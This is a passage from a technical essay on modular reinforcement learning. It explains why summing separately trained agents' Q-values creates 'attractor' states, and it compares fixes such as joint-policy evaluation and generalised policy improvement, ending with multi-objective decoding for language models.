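The reward formulas make this second comparison less convincing. Each module's reward is the reduction in the square of its own level's distance from the target. The single network's reward is the reduction in the square root of the sum of all four distances raised to the fourth power. A level stuck at 20 has a distance of 15, which dominates the sum. Suppose another level moves from a distance of 1 to its target while the other two are already on target. The matching module receives a reward of 1, but the single network receives √(15⁴ + 1) − √(15⁴), or about 0.002. If the researchers applied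 the formula as written, the single network had almost no incentive to correct the other three levels. Some of its failure may come from this formula rather than from having only one network.

The group's longer study, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), extended the comparison to various environments. Modular agents again explored without being made to, and they coped better with environments that changed over time. They also still kept their levels under control as the number of needs increased, which is encouraging given Humphrys's worry about large numbers of agents.

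The task in the 2022 experiment suits a plain sum because all four needs have the same target, rate of depletion and reward formula, so a point is worth the same in every module. The squared distances also make urgent needs count for more. Raising a level from 1 to 2 earns 7 points, because the squared distance falls from 16 to 9, while raising it from 4 to 5 earns only 1. Food therefore has more influence when the animal is very hungry, even though the weights stay the same.

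The animal was also short-sighted, because Dulberg and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.5, which had worked best for the single network. A reward ten steps away then counts for about a thousandth of its value, compared with about 90% at Tajmajer's discount factor of 0.99. Humphrys points out that choosing the highest sum of Q-values is the same as maximising the agents' combined reward only when the discount factor is 0, so that later rewards don't count. At 0.5, a module's wrong assumptions about what the animal will do ten steps later barely affect its scores, whereas at 0.99 they can determine which action is chosen.

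## Why do separately trained agents promise more than the combined system can deliver?

A Q-learning agent that shares a body with other agents calculates its Q-values as if it alone will choose all the later actions. Laroche and colleagues call this egocentric planning. Even if every agent's Q-values are right on that assumption, their sum can be wrong, because it adds up values from futures that cannot all happen.

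### Two goals and a robot that never moves

Laroche and colleagues show the problem in a task with one state and three actions. The robot can go to goal 1, which rewards agent 1, go to goal 2, which rewards agent 2, or stay where it is, which gives no reward and changes nothing. Reaching either goal ends the run. Suppose that each goal gives a reward of 1 and the discount factor γ is 0.9.

Agent 1 gives going to goal 1 a score of 1 and going to goal 2 a score of 0, because reaching goal 2 ends the run without agent 1's reward. Staying earns nothing now, but the robot could go to goal 1 on the next step, so agent 1 gives staying a score of 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. Agent 2 gives goal 2 a score of 1, goal 1 a score of 0, and staying a score of 0.9.

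| Action | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Total | Most the robot can really earn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to goal 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Go to goal 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Stay | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.9 |

Either agent on its own would send the robot straight to a goal. When their Q-values are added, staying scores 1.8 and going to a goal scores 1, so the robot stays. The 1.8 includes the value of reaching both goals on the next step, but the robot can reach only one of them. Staying leaves the state and the scores unchanged, so the robot stays forever and earns nothing.

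In this table, as in Tajmajer's, each agent ranks a different action first, and the action that both rank second gets the highest total. But here the scores follow from the rewards, and each agent's scores are correct by its own definition.

More training doesn't lower agent 1's score for staying. Each time the robot stays, the Q-learning update moves that score towards 0 + 0.9 × 1, where the 1 is the score of the best next action. The update uses this 1 even though the robot doesn't take that action, so the score for staying is still 0.9 after a thousand steps without reward.

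Changing the weights barely helps. With weight w on agent 1 and 1 − w on agent 2, staying totals 0.9 for every w, while moving to agent 1's goal totals w and moving to agent 2's goal totals 1 − w. The robot therefore moves only if w is above 0.9 or below 0.1, which leaves one agent with almost no weight. With Tajmajer's discount factor of 0.99, the limits are 0.99 and 0.01. The crash in his example requires nearly equal weights, but this failure occurs with almost any weights.

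The goals needn't be equally valuable. If their rewards are r₁ and r₂, the robot stays whenever γ(r₁ + r₂) is larger than both r₁ and r₂. With γ = 0.9 and rewards of 1 and 0.2, the total for staying is 1.08, so the robot gives up a reward of 1 it could have had at once.

### A sum of maxima is at least the maximum of the sum

The sum can overestimate what the robot will earn, but with accurate self-centred scores it can never underestimate the best that the robot could do. Write Qᵢ*(s, a) for agent i's Q-value when all later actions are the best ones for agent i, and Q*(s, a) for the optimal Q-value of the weighted reward. For non-negative weights and a shared discount factor,

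Q*(s, a) ≤ w₁Q₁*(s, a) + w₂Q₂*(s, a) + … + wₙQₙ*(s, a)

Let π be the best policy for the weighted reward. Q-values add up exactly under a single policy, so Q*(s, a) is the weighted sum of the agents' Q-values under π. Each agent's Q-value under π is at most its Q-value under the policy that is best for that agent alone. The weighted sum of these separately optimal Q-values is therefore at least as large as Q*(s, a).

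The left side is the largest total value that a single policy can achieve, while the right side is the sum of the values each agent would get from its own best policy. The two sides are equal if one policy is best for all the agents. In the two-goal task, the inequality for staying is 0.9 ≤ 1.8.

Singh and Cohn gave an early version of this upper limit for state values in *How to Dynamically Merge Markov Decision Processes*. They also pointed out that if no reward is negative, the robot can always earn at least as much as the best-placed agent would earn alone, by following that agent. In *Bounding the Optimal Value Function in Compositional Reinforcement Learning*, Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2023) state the upper limit for Q-values with any non-negative weights, including for tasks in which actions have random outcomes.

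Singh and Cohn also tested a player that chooses the action with the highest summed value. The player moves on a 5-by-5 grid, earns 0.5 for each step it avoids a predator and 1 for each piece of food, and makes a random move one time in ten. It performed well below the optimum, even though the solutions to the two separate tasks were already optimal.

Their algorithm treats the sum as an upper limit on each state's value rather than an estimate of it. It takes the largest single value as the lower limit and narrows the range by repeated updates, discarding any action whose upper limit falls below another action's lower limit. It reached the optimal policy with a fourth to a fifth of the roughly one million updates needed to solve the combined task from scratch. The separate solutions are therefore useful as long as the program also works out how the goals interfere.

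Haarnoja, Pong and colleagues (2018) say in *Composable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* that, for ordinary reinforcement learning, nothing guarantees that the summed Q-values will be close to the combined system's true values. They prove a guarantee for learners whose objective adds a bonus for varying their actions. These learners give every action some probability and better actions more. For them, the loss from acting on the combined Q-values is limited by how much the separate policies differ. The paper's robot arm combined a policy for stacking Lego bricks with one for avoiding a tower of bricks. This was a favourable case because there are many ways to avoid a tower, and most leave the arm free to stack.

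### The robot acts as if disagreement paid a bonus

Overestimation does no harm if it raises every action's total equally. In the two-goal task, though, the totals for going to either goal are correct, and only the total for staying is too high. Going to a goal settles the conflict between the agents, but staying postpones it, so the total for staying still includes the future reward each agent expects from its own goal.

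This can be made exact. In the next state s′, let D(s′) be the difference between the sum of the agents' separate best scores and the best total that any one action gets:

D(s′) = Σ wᵢ maxᵦ Qᵢ*(s′, b) − maxᵦ Σ wᵢ Qᵢ*(s′, b)

D is 0 if some action is best for every agent with a positive weight, and otherwise it is positive. Now write U(s, a) for the weighted sum of the agents' scores and r for the weighted reward. Each agent's score is its immediate reward plus γ times its own best score in the next state, so for actions with a certain outcome

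U(s, a) = r + γD(s′) + γ maxᵦ U(s′, b)

An optimal Q-value is the immediate reward plus γ times the best Q-value in the next state. U satisfies this equation with r + γD(s′) in place of r. The robot therefore behaves optimally for a different task, in which every step into a state s′ where the agents disagree adds γD(s′) to the reward.

In the two-goal task, the agents' separate best scores add up to 2 but the best total is 1.8, so D is 0.2 and each step of staying adds a phantom bonus of 0.18. With γ = 0.9, the bonuses from staying forever are worth 0.18 / (1 − 0.9) = 1.8, which is the total in the table. Going to a goal ends the run, so the bonuses stop.

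Adamczyk and colleagues use an auxiliary task of this kind to show that the sum exceeds the true optimal value by at most the largest total of phantom bonuses that any policy could collect. If the agents rarely disagree about anything important, this total is small and the sum is close to the true optimal value.

### Three fruits and a wall

Laroche and colleagues also give an example in which a player pushes into a wall, and unlike Tajmajer's, it is sound. The player moves on a grid in four directions and stands just north of a wall. Three fruits are each two steps away, to the north, east and west. Each fruit has its own agent and gives a reward of 1. Pushing into the wall carries no penalty and leaves the player in place.

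A fruit that the player reaches with its second move is worth γ now. If the player pushes into the wall first, it reaches every fruit one step later, so each agent scores the push at γ². If the player steps north instead, the northern fruit is still worth γ, but the other two are now three steps away, so their agents score the move at γ³. Stepping east or west is just as good as stepping north.

| Action | Total | With γ = 0.9 |
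|---|---|---|
| Push south into the wall | 3γ² | 2.43 |
| Step north, east or west | γ + 2γ³ | 2.36 |

The push has the higher summed score if 3γ² > γ + 2γ³, which rearranges to (2γ − 1)(1 − γ) > 0 and holds for every γ between 0.5 and 1. A push changes nothing, so the player keeps pushing forever. It could instead collect the fruits one after another, four steps apart, for a discounted total of γ + γ⁵ + γ⁹, or about 1.88 when γ = 0.9. Each agent's score for pushing is correct if the player heads for that agent's fruit on the next step, but the sum includes all three scores even though the player can head for only one fruit.

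Adding an agent that penalises bumps would stop the player pushing against the wall, but the player still wouldn't eat. With γ = 0.9, pushing totals only 0.072 more than stepping away, so any larger penalty would make the player step away, say to the north. The northern fruit is then right beside it. Eating this fruit totals 1 + 2γ⁴, or 2.31, but going back to the wall totals 2.43 again, because all three fruits are within two steps of there. So the player keeps stepping away and returning without eating.

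An earlier version of the paper by Laroche and colleagues gives an example with no wall. The player stands in one corner of a 2-by-2 square with eight fruits around the outside, two of them right beside it. The agents' Q-values add up to 1 + γ + γ² + 3γ³ + 2γ⁴ for eating one of these two fruits, and to 2γ + 4γ² + 2γ³ for moving to a neighbouring cell of the square. With γ = 0.9, the totals are 6.21 and 6.50, so the player moves within the square. It is then in another corner, where the totals are the same by symmetry, and it can keep moving forever without eating anything.

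### Attractors and Buridan's ass

Laroche and colleagues call such states attractors. State x is an attractor if

maxₐ Σ wᵢQᵢ*(x, a) < γ Σ wᵢ maxₐ Qᵢ*(x, a)

The left side is the highest total that any available action gets. The right side is the total for staying in x for one step, after which each agent would expect its own best score. Their Theorem 2, that a state is an attractor exactly when the robot would choose to stay there if it could, follows almost directly. The definition doesn't require staying to be possible. If it isn't, the attractor may be harmless, because the robot has to leave, or it may belong to a group of attractors among which the robot wanders, as in the square with eight fruits.

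The situation resembles Buridan's ass, the donkey that is equally hungry and thirsty, can't decide between food and water, and dies. Laroche and colleagues argue that randomness doesn't fix an attractor, whereas a coin toss is usually thought to be enough to save the donkey. In the two-goal task, the goals tie at 1 but staying scores 1.8, so there is no tie for the highest score that a coin toss could break. The example with rewards of 1 and 0.2 shows that an attractor can also form when the goals are not equally attractive, although a donkey with those preferences would have no trouble choosing.

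Unlike random tie-breaking, occasional random moves would work in the two-goal task, since one accidental step ends the run at a goal. They are less useful when the goals are further away. In the three-fruit case with γ = 0.9, a random step north brings the player next to a fruit, but its next deliberate move is back to the wall, so it would need two lucky steps in a row to reach the fruit.

### Which tasks have no attractors?

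Laroche and colleagues prove two conditions that rule out attractors. The one in Theorem 3 is that every agent must be "progressive", meaning that it scores no action below γ times its best score. For such an agent, an action at worst wastes one step. Every action's total is then at least as high as the total for staying, so no state can be an attractor. Their example is scheduling, where each agent is responsible for progress on one job and work on the other jobs only delays it.

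Moving around a map doesn't qualify, because a step in the wrong direction sets an agent back more than a wasted step does. Tasks that can end with some goals unmet don't qualify either. In the two-goal task, agent 1 gives goal 2 a value of 0 and staying a value of 0.9.

Theorem 4 does apply to some navigation tasks, at the price of a low discount factor. Its conditions are:

- actions have certain outcomes, and the robot can undo any action with one further action
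- no reward is negative
- γ is at most 1 / (number of actions − 1)

To see where the limit comes from, group the agents by the action that each likes best, and add up the weighted best scores within each group. Let G be the largest group total, and O the combined total of all the other groups. If the robot takes the largest group's favourite action, that group gets G. The other agents lose at most two steps, one for the move and one for undoing it, so they get at least γ²O. Staying would get γ(G + O). The move is at least as good as staying if

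G + γ²O ≥ γ(G + O)

which simplifies to G ≥ γO. With |A| actions there are at most |A| − 1 other groups, and none has a total above G, so O is at most (|A| − 1)G. A discount factor of 1/(|A| − 1) or less is therefore always low enough.

With four directions, the limit on the discount factor is 1/3. At that limit, a reward five steps away counts for only 0.4% of its value, so the guarantee covers only very short-sighted robots. Laroche and colleagues argue that a limit of 1/(|A| − 2), or 1/2 with four directions, is enough in practice, because a robot can get stuck only if at least one action keeps it among the attractors. This agrees with the three-fruit case, where the robot starts getting stuck above 0.5.

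Tajmajer's vacuum cleaner meets none of the theorem's conditions. It can't undo a forward move with a single action, it receives penalties, and its discount factor is 0.99. The theorem therefore can't rule out attractors for the vacuum cleaner, though it may not have any.

Whether an agent moves at all can depend on how easily it can undo the move. If a robot in a flat corridor has two equal goals at the same distance on either side, then G equals O, the condition G ≥ γO holds for every γ below 1, and the robot sets off towards one of them. In the earlier version of their paper, Laroche and colleagues instead put a car on top of a hill, with a goal at the bottom of each side. Driving down is quicker than driving back up, so after the car starts down one side, the other goal takes much longer to reach. If one step down takes three steps to undo, moving beats staying only if 1 + γ⁴ is larger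 than 2γ. With γ = 0.9, the first is 1.66 and the second is 1.8, so the car stays on the hilltop.

Without attractors, the robot keeps making progress towards some goal as long as there is one to reach, but it may still pursue the goals in a poor order or take a poor route.

### Both agents can agree and be wrong

So far the agents have disagreed about the next action. They can also agree on that action and still choose badly if they disagree about what to do afterwards.

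Suppose a cleaning robot stands between two doors and can visit only one more room before its run ends. Door B leads to a room with some dirt and a weak charger, worth 0.7 to the dirt agent and 0.7 to the recharging agent. Door A leads to a fork. One branch leads to a room with a lot of dirt, worth 1 to the dirt agent and 0 to the recharging agent. The other leads to a room with a good charger, worth 0 to the dirt agent and 1 to the recharging agent. Reaching either of these rooms takes one more step than reaching the room behind door B, and the discount factor γ is 0.9.

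| Option | Dirt agent | Recharging agent | Total | What the robot really gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Door A, then a choice | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| Door B | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

Each agent scores door A as if that agent will choose the turn at the fork. Both give A their highest score, so A also has the highest sum. But at the fork one of them gets nothing, and the robot ends up with 0.9 instead of 1.4.

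Changing the weights can't fix this. With weights w and 1 − w, door A totals 0.9 and door B totals 0.7 for every w, but B is actually the better door when w is between about 0.22 and 0.78.

The guarantee that a dominated action can't win now hurts the robot. Every agent scores A above B, so B is dominated and the sum can never select it. A majority vote would also choose A, as would Humphrys's rule of minimising the largest loss. Restricting the arbitrator to actions that some agent ranks first would leave only A. A person who checked for problems by looking for disagreement between the agents would find none until the robot reached the fork.

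### A trained agent that pushes into a wall beside the treasure

Attractors also occur in systems that learned their Q-values. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues trained several kinds of learner on a small grid with cliffs, a monster, gold bars worth 10 and a treasure worth 15. A run ends when the player reaches the treasure, falls off a cliff or meets the monster. One learner used the self-centred form of van Seijen and colleagues' architecture, with a separate set of Q-values for each type of reward.

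This player reached the cell directly below the treasure, then kept moving right into a wall until the run timed out. The scores for the four types of reward showed why. Going up to the treasure ends the run, so the gold agent scored that action at zero. Its score for any action that kept the run going still included gold it could later collect from among the cliffs. With the experiment's discount factor of 0.99, a one-step delay lowers the value of the treasure only from 15 to 14.85, so even a small expected gold reward outweighs the loss. Two other kinds of learner, whose scores took the combined choices into account, learned the optimal route on the same grid.

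Juozapaitis and colleagues conclude that a player acting on such a sum can do arbitrarily badly even with unlimited training. The two-goal task shows this, because the robot would still earn nothing if both rewards were a thousand times larger.

Their second test, a simulated moon landing, is harder to interpret. The self-centred learner learned to prefer crashing, apparently to avoid further penalties for fuel and speed. But the researchers also found that training had produced large positive scores for types of reward that can only be negative. They traced these to small early errors that later updates amplified, so the crashes may have had more than one cause.

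### Pac-Boy with a short and a long view

Self-centred scores are, however, easy to learn. Laroche and colleagues tested this on a 5-by-5 grid with five fruits. The true optimal value of a position depends on which of the 120 possible orders of visiting the fruits is best. The self-centred value is the sum of γᵈ over the fruits, where d is the distance to each one. With exact values, the players that took the order into account did much better. But when neural networks had to learn the values from 1,000 examples, the self-centred values were the easiest to learn. Performance still tended to drop sharply as γ approached 1, which the researchers attributed to attractors.

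The main experiment used Pac-Boy, the simplified Pac-Man game described earlier. The maze measures 11 by 11 cells, and each possible fruit position has a 50% chance of containing a fruit. The player gains 1 point for eating a fruit and loses 10 for touching either of two randomly moving ghosts. There is no penalty for bumping into a wall. The game ends when the last fruit is gone or after 300 steps. A perfect player would average 37.5 points, and a player that moves at random averages about −80.

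Each possible fruit and each ghost has its own agent, and the arbitrator adds up their scores with equal weights. A fruit's agent takes part only while that fruit is uneaten, so about 40 agents are active at the start of a game. Training lasted 50 rounds of 20,000 steps, with 80 test games after each round.

With a discount factor of γ = 0.4, the self-centred player was close to optimal. It learned faster than any other version and tended to finish its games about 20 steps sooner. A standard deep Q-network trained as a single learner stopped improving at around 20 points. At γ = 0.4 the player mostly heads for the nearest fruit, which happens to be a good strategy in this maze. This value is above the guaranteed limit of 1/3 but below the practical limit of 1/2.

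With γ = 0.9, the same design did barely better than the weakest method in the comparison, a single learner with a simple linear formula. Laroche and colleagues report that the player went straight to the middle of the maze, stood still until a ghost came close, dodged it perfectly, and ate little. One would expect an attractor in the middle, since there are fruits on all sides.

The ghost agents don't cause this. In the earlier version of the paper, Laroche and colleagues explain that these agents only push the player away from something, so they have no goal that would still have value after a delay. Each ghost agent also makes the self-centred assumption that the player will keep dodging, but this does little harm because a penalty of 10 is usually large enough to make it true.

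Using a low discount factor as a simple remedy has a drawback, because it makes the player almost ignore distant rewards. With γ = 0.4, a fruit that the player will eat with its tenth move is worth 0.0003 now, compared with 0.39 at γ = 0.9. To test the effect, Laroche and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 or 0.1 to every agent's reward at every step. The noise averages zero, so it leaves the true Q-values unchanged but makes them harder to estimate. At γ = 0.4, a fruit that the player will eat with its sixth move is worth about 0.01, about the same as the standard deviation of the weaker noise.

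The self-centred player became very unstable with any noise, because its agents could reliably detect only nearby fruits. A higher discount factor would have let them detect fruits farther away, but it would also have brought the attractors back. A version whose agents evaluated the arbitrator's actual later choices could use a discount factor of γ = 0.9, and it did better than the self-centred player even with 100 times the noise variance.

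## Does it help if each agent predicts what the whole system will do?

The attractors arose because each agent scored actions as if it alone would choose all later ones. The obvious fix is to have each agent assume, correctly, that the arbitrator will choose them. This is joint-policy evaluation, which Laroche and colleagues call empathic planning.

### Under one policy, the sum is exact

Take any policy π for the robot, good or bad. Write Qᵢ(s, a; π) for the discounted reward that agent i can expect if the robot takes action a in state s and then follows π. If rᵢ,ₜ is agent i's reward after t further steps, then

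Σ wᵢQᵢ(s, a; π) = Σ wᵢ E[rᵢ,₀ + γrᵢ,₁ + γ²rᵢ,₂ + …]

= E[Σ wᵢrᵢ,₀ + γ Σ wᵢrᵢ,₁ + γ² Σ wᵢrᵢ,₂ + …]

The last line is the Q-value of the weighted reward under π. We can always move the weights inside the expectation, but grouping the rewards by time step works only if all the agents use the same γ.

Because the sum is a true Q-value, the arbitrator can use it to improve on π. If the robot takes the action with the highest total in some state and then returns to π, it can't do worse than π, because π's own action was among the options. The same holds in every state, so taking the highest total at every step is also at least as good as π.

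The agents can then score their actions again under the improved policy, and the arbitrator can choose again. A task with finitely many states and actions has finitely many deterministic policies, so the improvements eventually stop. When they do, no action in any state scores higher than the one the policy already takes, so the policy is optimal for the weighted reward. Adding self-centred scores doesn't guarantee this, because the sum is usually not the Q-value of any policy.

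### The two goals again

In the two-goal task, the robot can go to either goal for a reward of 1 or stay where it is, and γ is 0.9. The total for going to a goal is always 1. The total for staying depends on what the robot does next.

| What the robot does after staying once | Agent 1's score for staying | Agent 2's score for staying | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays forever | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Goes to goal 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
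| Goes to goal 2 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Staying never wins, because no row credits the robot with reaching both goals.

A robot that starts with the self-centred scores can also learn to leave. At first, staying totals 1.8, so the arbitrator stays. Each agent then updates its score for staying towards 0.9 times that same score, because the arbitrator will choose to stay next. With a step size of 1, the total falls to 1.62, then 1.46, and reaches 0.96 after six updates. That is below 1, so the robot goes to a goal.

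The agents have to make the same prediction, including about how the arbitrator breaks ties. If agent 1 assumed that a tie leads to goal 1 and agent 2 assumed that it leads to goal 2, the total for staying would again be 1.8.

Joint-policy evaluation also fixes the case of the two doors, where both agents preferred door A and each expected to choose the turn at the fork behind it. Only one of them can get the turn it wants, so door A now totals 0.9. Door B totals 1.4, so the robot takes door B.

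### Agents that learn together

An agent doesn't need a separate model of the arbitrator to learn such scores. With Sarsa, it updates towards its own score for the action that the robot really takes next. If all the agents use the same step size α, multiplying each agent's update by its weight and adding them up gives

Q_total(s, a) ← Q_total(s, a) + α [ r + γ · Q_total(s′, a′) − Q_total(s, a) ]

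where r is the weighted reward. This is the Sarsa update for a single learner. With full tables, the agents together therefore behave exactly like one learner trained on the weighted reward, which explains why Russell and Zimdars get a globally optimal policy from local Sarsa and not from local Q-learning. They illustrated their results in two domains, racing and scheduling, and note that in some cases the agents can also work with much smaller sets of states and actions.

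Juozapaitis and colleagues point out that Sarsa evaluates the robot's behaviour during training, including the random moves it makes to explore. This is a drawback because engineers usually switch these moves off afterwards, and the scores then describe a robot that performs worse than the one in use. Exploring less doesn't solve this, because the agents need experience of the actions that the arbitrator normally avoids.

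Juozapaitis and colleagues therefore use a form of Q-learning that Kok and Vlassis had proposed for teams of agents. After each step, the program finds the action a⁺ with the highest *total* in the new state, and every agent updates towards

rᵢ + γ · Qᵢ(s′, a⁺)

In ordinary Q-learning, each agent would update its values as if its own favourite action came next. If every agent instead uses the action with the highest weighted total, their weighted updates add up to the Q-learning update for a single learner, so the standard proof shows that the total converges to the optimal Q-value.

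Juozapaitis and colleagues also prove that each agent's own scores converge to the correct values for the optimal policy. This is harder to prove because the shared action keeps changing early in training, and an agent's errors need not shrink from one update to the next. They show that the errors start to shrink reliably after a finite number of updates. The theorem covers agents that store their scores in tables, not in neural networks.

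The experiments used neural networks anyway. On the small grid where the self-centred player pushed into a wall beside the treasure, the average error of the jointly trained agents' scores fell almost to zero. In the simulated moon landing, both the Sarsa and Q-learning versions learned to land safely and consistently.

The researchers also learned from the accurate scores that the lander's choices near the landing pad depended almost entirely on extra rewards the designers had added to guide learning, such as those for low speed and closeness to the pad. The penalty for crashing hardly affected these choices.

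### What if an agent sees only part of the state?

Laroche and colleagues prove a similar result (Theorem 5). If every agent sees the full state, joint-policy evaluation converges to the optimal policy for the weighted reward. The proof adds up the agents' equations. Each agent's score equals its reward plus γ times its score for the arbitrator's next action, so the total equals the weighted reward plus γ times the total for that action. Because the arbitrator always picks the action with the highest total, this is the equation for optimal Q-values, which has only one solution.

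The condition removes much of the reason for splitting the task. In Pac-Boy, each fruit's agent ignores all the other fruits, so it can't predict what the arbitrator will do. Suppose its fruit lies just left of a junction, and the player turns left in half of all games, depending on where the other fruits are. If the fruit is worth 1 when the player turns left and almost nothing otherwise, the agent will learn a score of about 0.5 for the junction, which is wrong in every game.

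Such errors can cancel. In the two-goal task, if each agent estimates that the robot will go to that agent's goal half the time, each scores staying at 0.45, and the total is 0.9, which is correct. The errors aren't guaranteed to cancel in general, and Laroche and colleagues don't claim that learning will converge, though it always did in their experiments. On Pac-Boy with γ = 0.9, the value at which the self-centred player got stuck, the agents learned a near-optimal policy within 10 of the 50 training rounds, although the player had trouble eating the last few fruits.

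### Assuming that the robot will move at random

A less demanding option is to give all the agents the same assumption, one that doesn't depend on the arbitrator. Laroche and colleagues call this agnostic planning: each agent scores an action as if the robot will choose every later action at random. An agent can work this out from its own part of the state because it doesn't need to know what the others want. All the scores are based on the same policy, so they add up exactly.

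In the two-goal task, picking among the three actions at random is worth 0.476 to each agent. Staying for one step therefore scores 0.43 with each agent and 0.86 in total. The robot goes to a goal instead, because that has a higher total.

By the improvement argument, a robot that acts on these totals does at least as well as one that moves at random. If no reward is negative and moving at random has some chance of earning a positive one, the robot can't stay stuck forever, because it would then earn less than one that moves at random.

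"Better than random" is a low standard, though, and the assumption makes the robot too cautious. Suppose there is a reward of 1 at the far side of a narrow plank. Once on the plank, the robot can step forward to the reward, step back and end the attempt with nothing, or step off to the left or right and lose 10. A competent robot would walk across. A robot moving at random would get (1 + 0 − 10 − 10) / 4 = −4.75 on average, so with that assumption the robot would not step onto the plank unless the reward exceeded 20.

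Laroche and colleagues saw this in Pac-Boy, where the player failed to collect fruits efficiently near the ghosts and only rarely finished them all.

### Ms. Pac-Man

The best-known use of random-policy scores is the Hybrid Reward Architecture, which van Seijen and colleagues applied to the Atari game *Ms. Pac-Man* in 2017. The player eats pellets in a maze and avoids four ghosts. Eating a power pellet briefly turns the ghosts blue and lets the player eat them.

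The program learned close to 1,800 value functions, each for reaching one location in one of the game's four mazes by random moves. Each needs only about a thousand states, whereas the full game has around 10⁷⁷. The program scores each object by multiplying the value function for the object's current location by a fixed number: 10 for a pellet, 50 for a power pellet, 200 for a fruit, 1,000 for a blue ghost and −1,000 for a dangerous one. It then adds the objects' scores for each move.

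The first version did badly because it kept repeating a bad path, which the researchers describe as "like a robot hitting a wall continuously". The guarantee against getting stuck doesn't apply here, because there are penalties and the program scores a moving ghost as if it will stay where it is. Adding random scores for the first 50 steps of each game got the player moving.

The player's score then climbed to about 10,000 points and began to fall. When only a few pellets were left, the ghosts' scores outweighed the pellets' scores, so the player avoided the ghosts instead of finishing the level. This problem got worse as the player learned to predict the ghosts better. Van Seijen and colleagues fixed it by rescaling the combined score of everything edible to between 0 and 1 and reducing the ghost multiplier to −10.

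| Player | Usual starting position | Random starting positions |
|---|---|---|
| Hybrid Reward Architecture | 25,304 | 23,770 |
| Human | 15,693 | 15,375 |
| Best earlier program | 6,673 | 2,251 |

The program received the positions of the objects rather than raw pixels, but that alone doesn't explain its lead. A3C, a standard single learner, received similar information and scored only 2,423 from the usual start, even after training on more than five times as many frames. The rescaling and a bonus for trying unfamiliar moves also contributed, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of adding random-policy scores.

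### Scoring each agent's policy on every reward

Random moves are a poor prediction of what the robot will do. The agents' own policies are better, and Barreto and colleagues developed a method called generalised policy improvement that uses them.

Let πᵢ be the policy that agent i would follow alone. Usually the agent estimates only how much of its *own* reward πᵢ will bring. Here it also estimates how much of every other agent's reward πᵢ will bring. This list of estimates, one per reward, is an example of what researchers call successor features. For any weights, the weighted sum of the list is the exact value of following πᵢ. The arbitrator gives each action the value it has under the best of these policies,

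maxᵢ Σⱼ wⱼQⱼ(s, a; πᵢ)

and picks the action with the highest result. The self-centred sum uses the same quantities in a different order. Each agent's own policy is the best one for its own reward, so that sum equals

Σⱼ wⱼ maxᵢ Qⱼ(s, a; πᵢ)

With the maximum inside the sum, each reward can come from a different policy, although the robot can follow only one. Moving the maximum outside the sum requires all the rewards to come from the same policy.

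In the two-goal task with equal weights of 1, if the robot stays and then follows agent 1's policy, agent 1 gets 0.9 and agent 2 gets nothing. If it follows agent 2's policy instead, the values are swapped. Either way, the total for staying is 0.9. The total for going to a goal is 1, so the robot goes to a goal.

With exact estimates, the resulting policy is at least as good as every agent's own policy. Let M be the arbitrator's highest score in a given state. M is at least the value of following any one agent's policy from that state, and the robot can obtain M by taking the chosen action and then following some agent's policy. In the next state the arbitrator chooses again, and its new highest score is at least the value of continuing with that policy. The robot therefore obtains at least M.

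The robot can do better than it would by following any single agent. In the two-door case, both agents' own policies go through door A, for a total of 0.9 whichever agent then chooses the turn. Door B gives a total of 1.4 under either policy, so the robot takes door B, which neither agent would have chosen.

This works because door B leads directly to the compromise room. Suppose door B instead opened onto a corridor, with the compromise room at one end and a longer route to the fork at the other. Both agents' policies would take the longer route, so neither policy's estimates would include the compromise room. The robot would go through door A and miss that room.

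The method also needs more estimates. Three agents need nine sets of Q-values instead of three, and 40 agents need 1,600. Each set can also be larger. In the example of the rabbit, wolf and food, an agent that estimates how often the food-seeking policy will run into the wolf has to track all three, which takes 15,625 states instead of 625.

### New weights make old predictions stale

The agents have to relearn joint-policy scores when the weights change, but the old scores are still useful. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* notes that each agent's target stays the same when the weights vary, so the old scores can be combined with any new weights to give the value of the old policy. The arbitrator can improve on that policy at once, but one improvement may not be enough.

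In the original two-door example, suppose the robot learned with weights of 0.9 on dirt and 0.1 on recharging. It goes through door A and turns towards the dirt. If the owner then swaps the weights, the best plan is to go through door A and turn towards the good charger, which is worth 0.81. But the robot's old scores for door A are 0.9 for dirt and 0 for recharging, which total 0.09 with the new weights. Door B totals 0.7, so the robot takes door B. This is far better than its old behaviour but not the best it could do. It needs another round of learning to find out that door A now leads to the charger.

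Generalised policy improvement handles this change without more learning. Under its own policy, the recharging agent goes through door A to the charger, so its estimates already include the 0.81.

### Language models with several objectives

Developers of language models face the same choice between retraining and combining. They may want answers that are helpful, harmless and funny, in proportions that vary by user. *MATO* (2026) points out that training on a weighted reward requires a separate model for each set of weights. Developers can instead steer the model as it generates text.

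A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The text so far is the state, and the next token is the action. In *Common-agency Games for Multi-Objective Test-Time Alignment* (2026), the user gives each objective a weight, and a separate reward model for each objective scores the text token by token. The system uses these scores to adjust the probabilities of the next token, and the adjustments determine how likely each whole answer becomes.

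Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, start from several models, each tuned for one reward. Tuning usually includes a penalty for straying from the original model π₀. With the standard penalty, the ideal tuned model gives an answer y a probability proportional to

π₀(y) · exp(Rᵢ(y) / β)

where Rᵢ(y) is the reward for the whole answer and β sets the strength of the penalty. Replace Rᵢ with the weighted reward, with weights that add up to 1, and the ideal model's probabilities are proportional to

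π₁(y)^w₁ · π₂(y)^w₂ · …

Taking logarithms turns this into a fixed-weight sum of the models' log-probabilities. For whole answers, the sum is exact.

Nobody can list every possible answer, so Shi and colleagues apply the formula to one token at a time and choose the token with the highest result. They expect this to lose little. But a model's probability for the next token reflects how that model would finish the answer, so the combined system is again adding scores that each assume a single model will choose all the remaining tokens.

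An invented example with two equally weighted models shows the difference. An answer can be A followed by x or y, or it can be B alone.

| Answer | Model 1 | Model 2 | Combined as whole answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, then x | 59% | 1% | 14% |
| A, then y | 1% | 59% | 14% |
| B | 40% | 40% | 72% |

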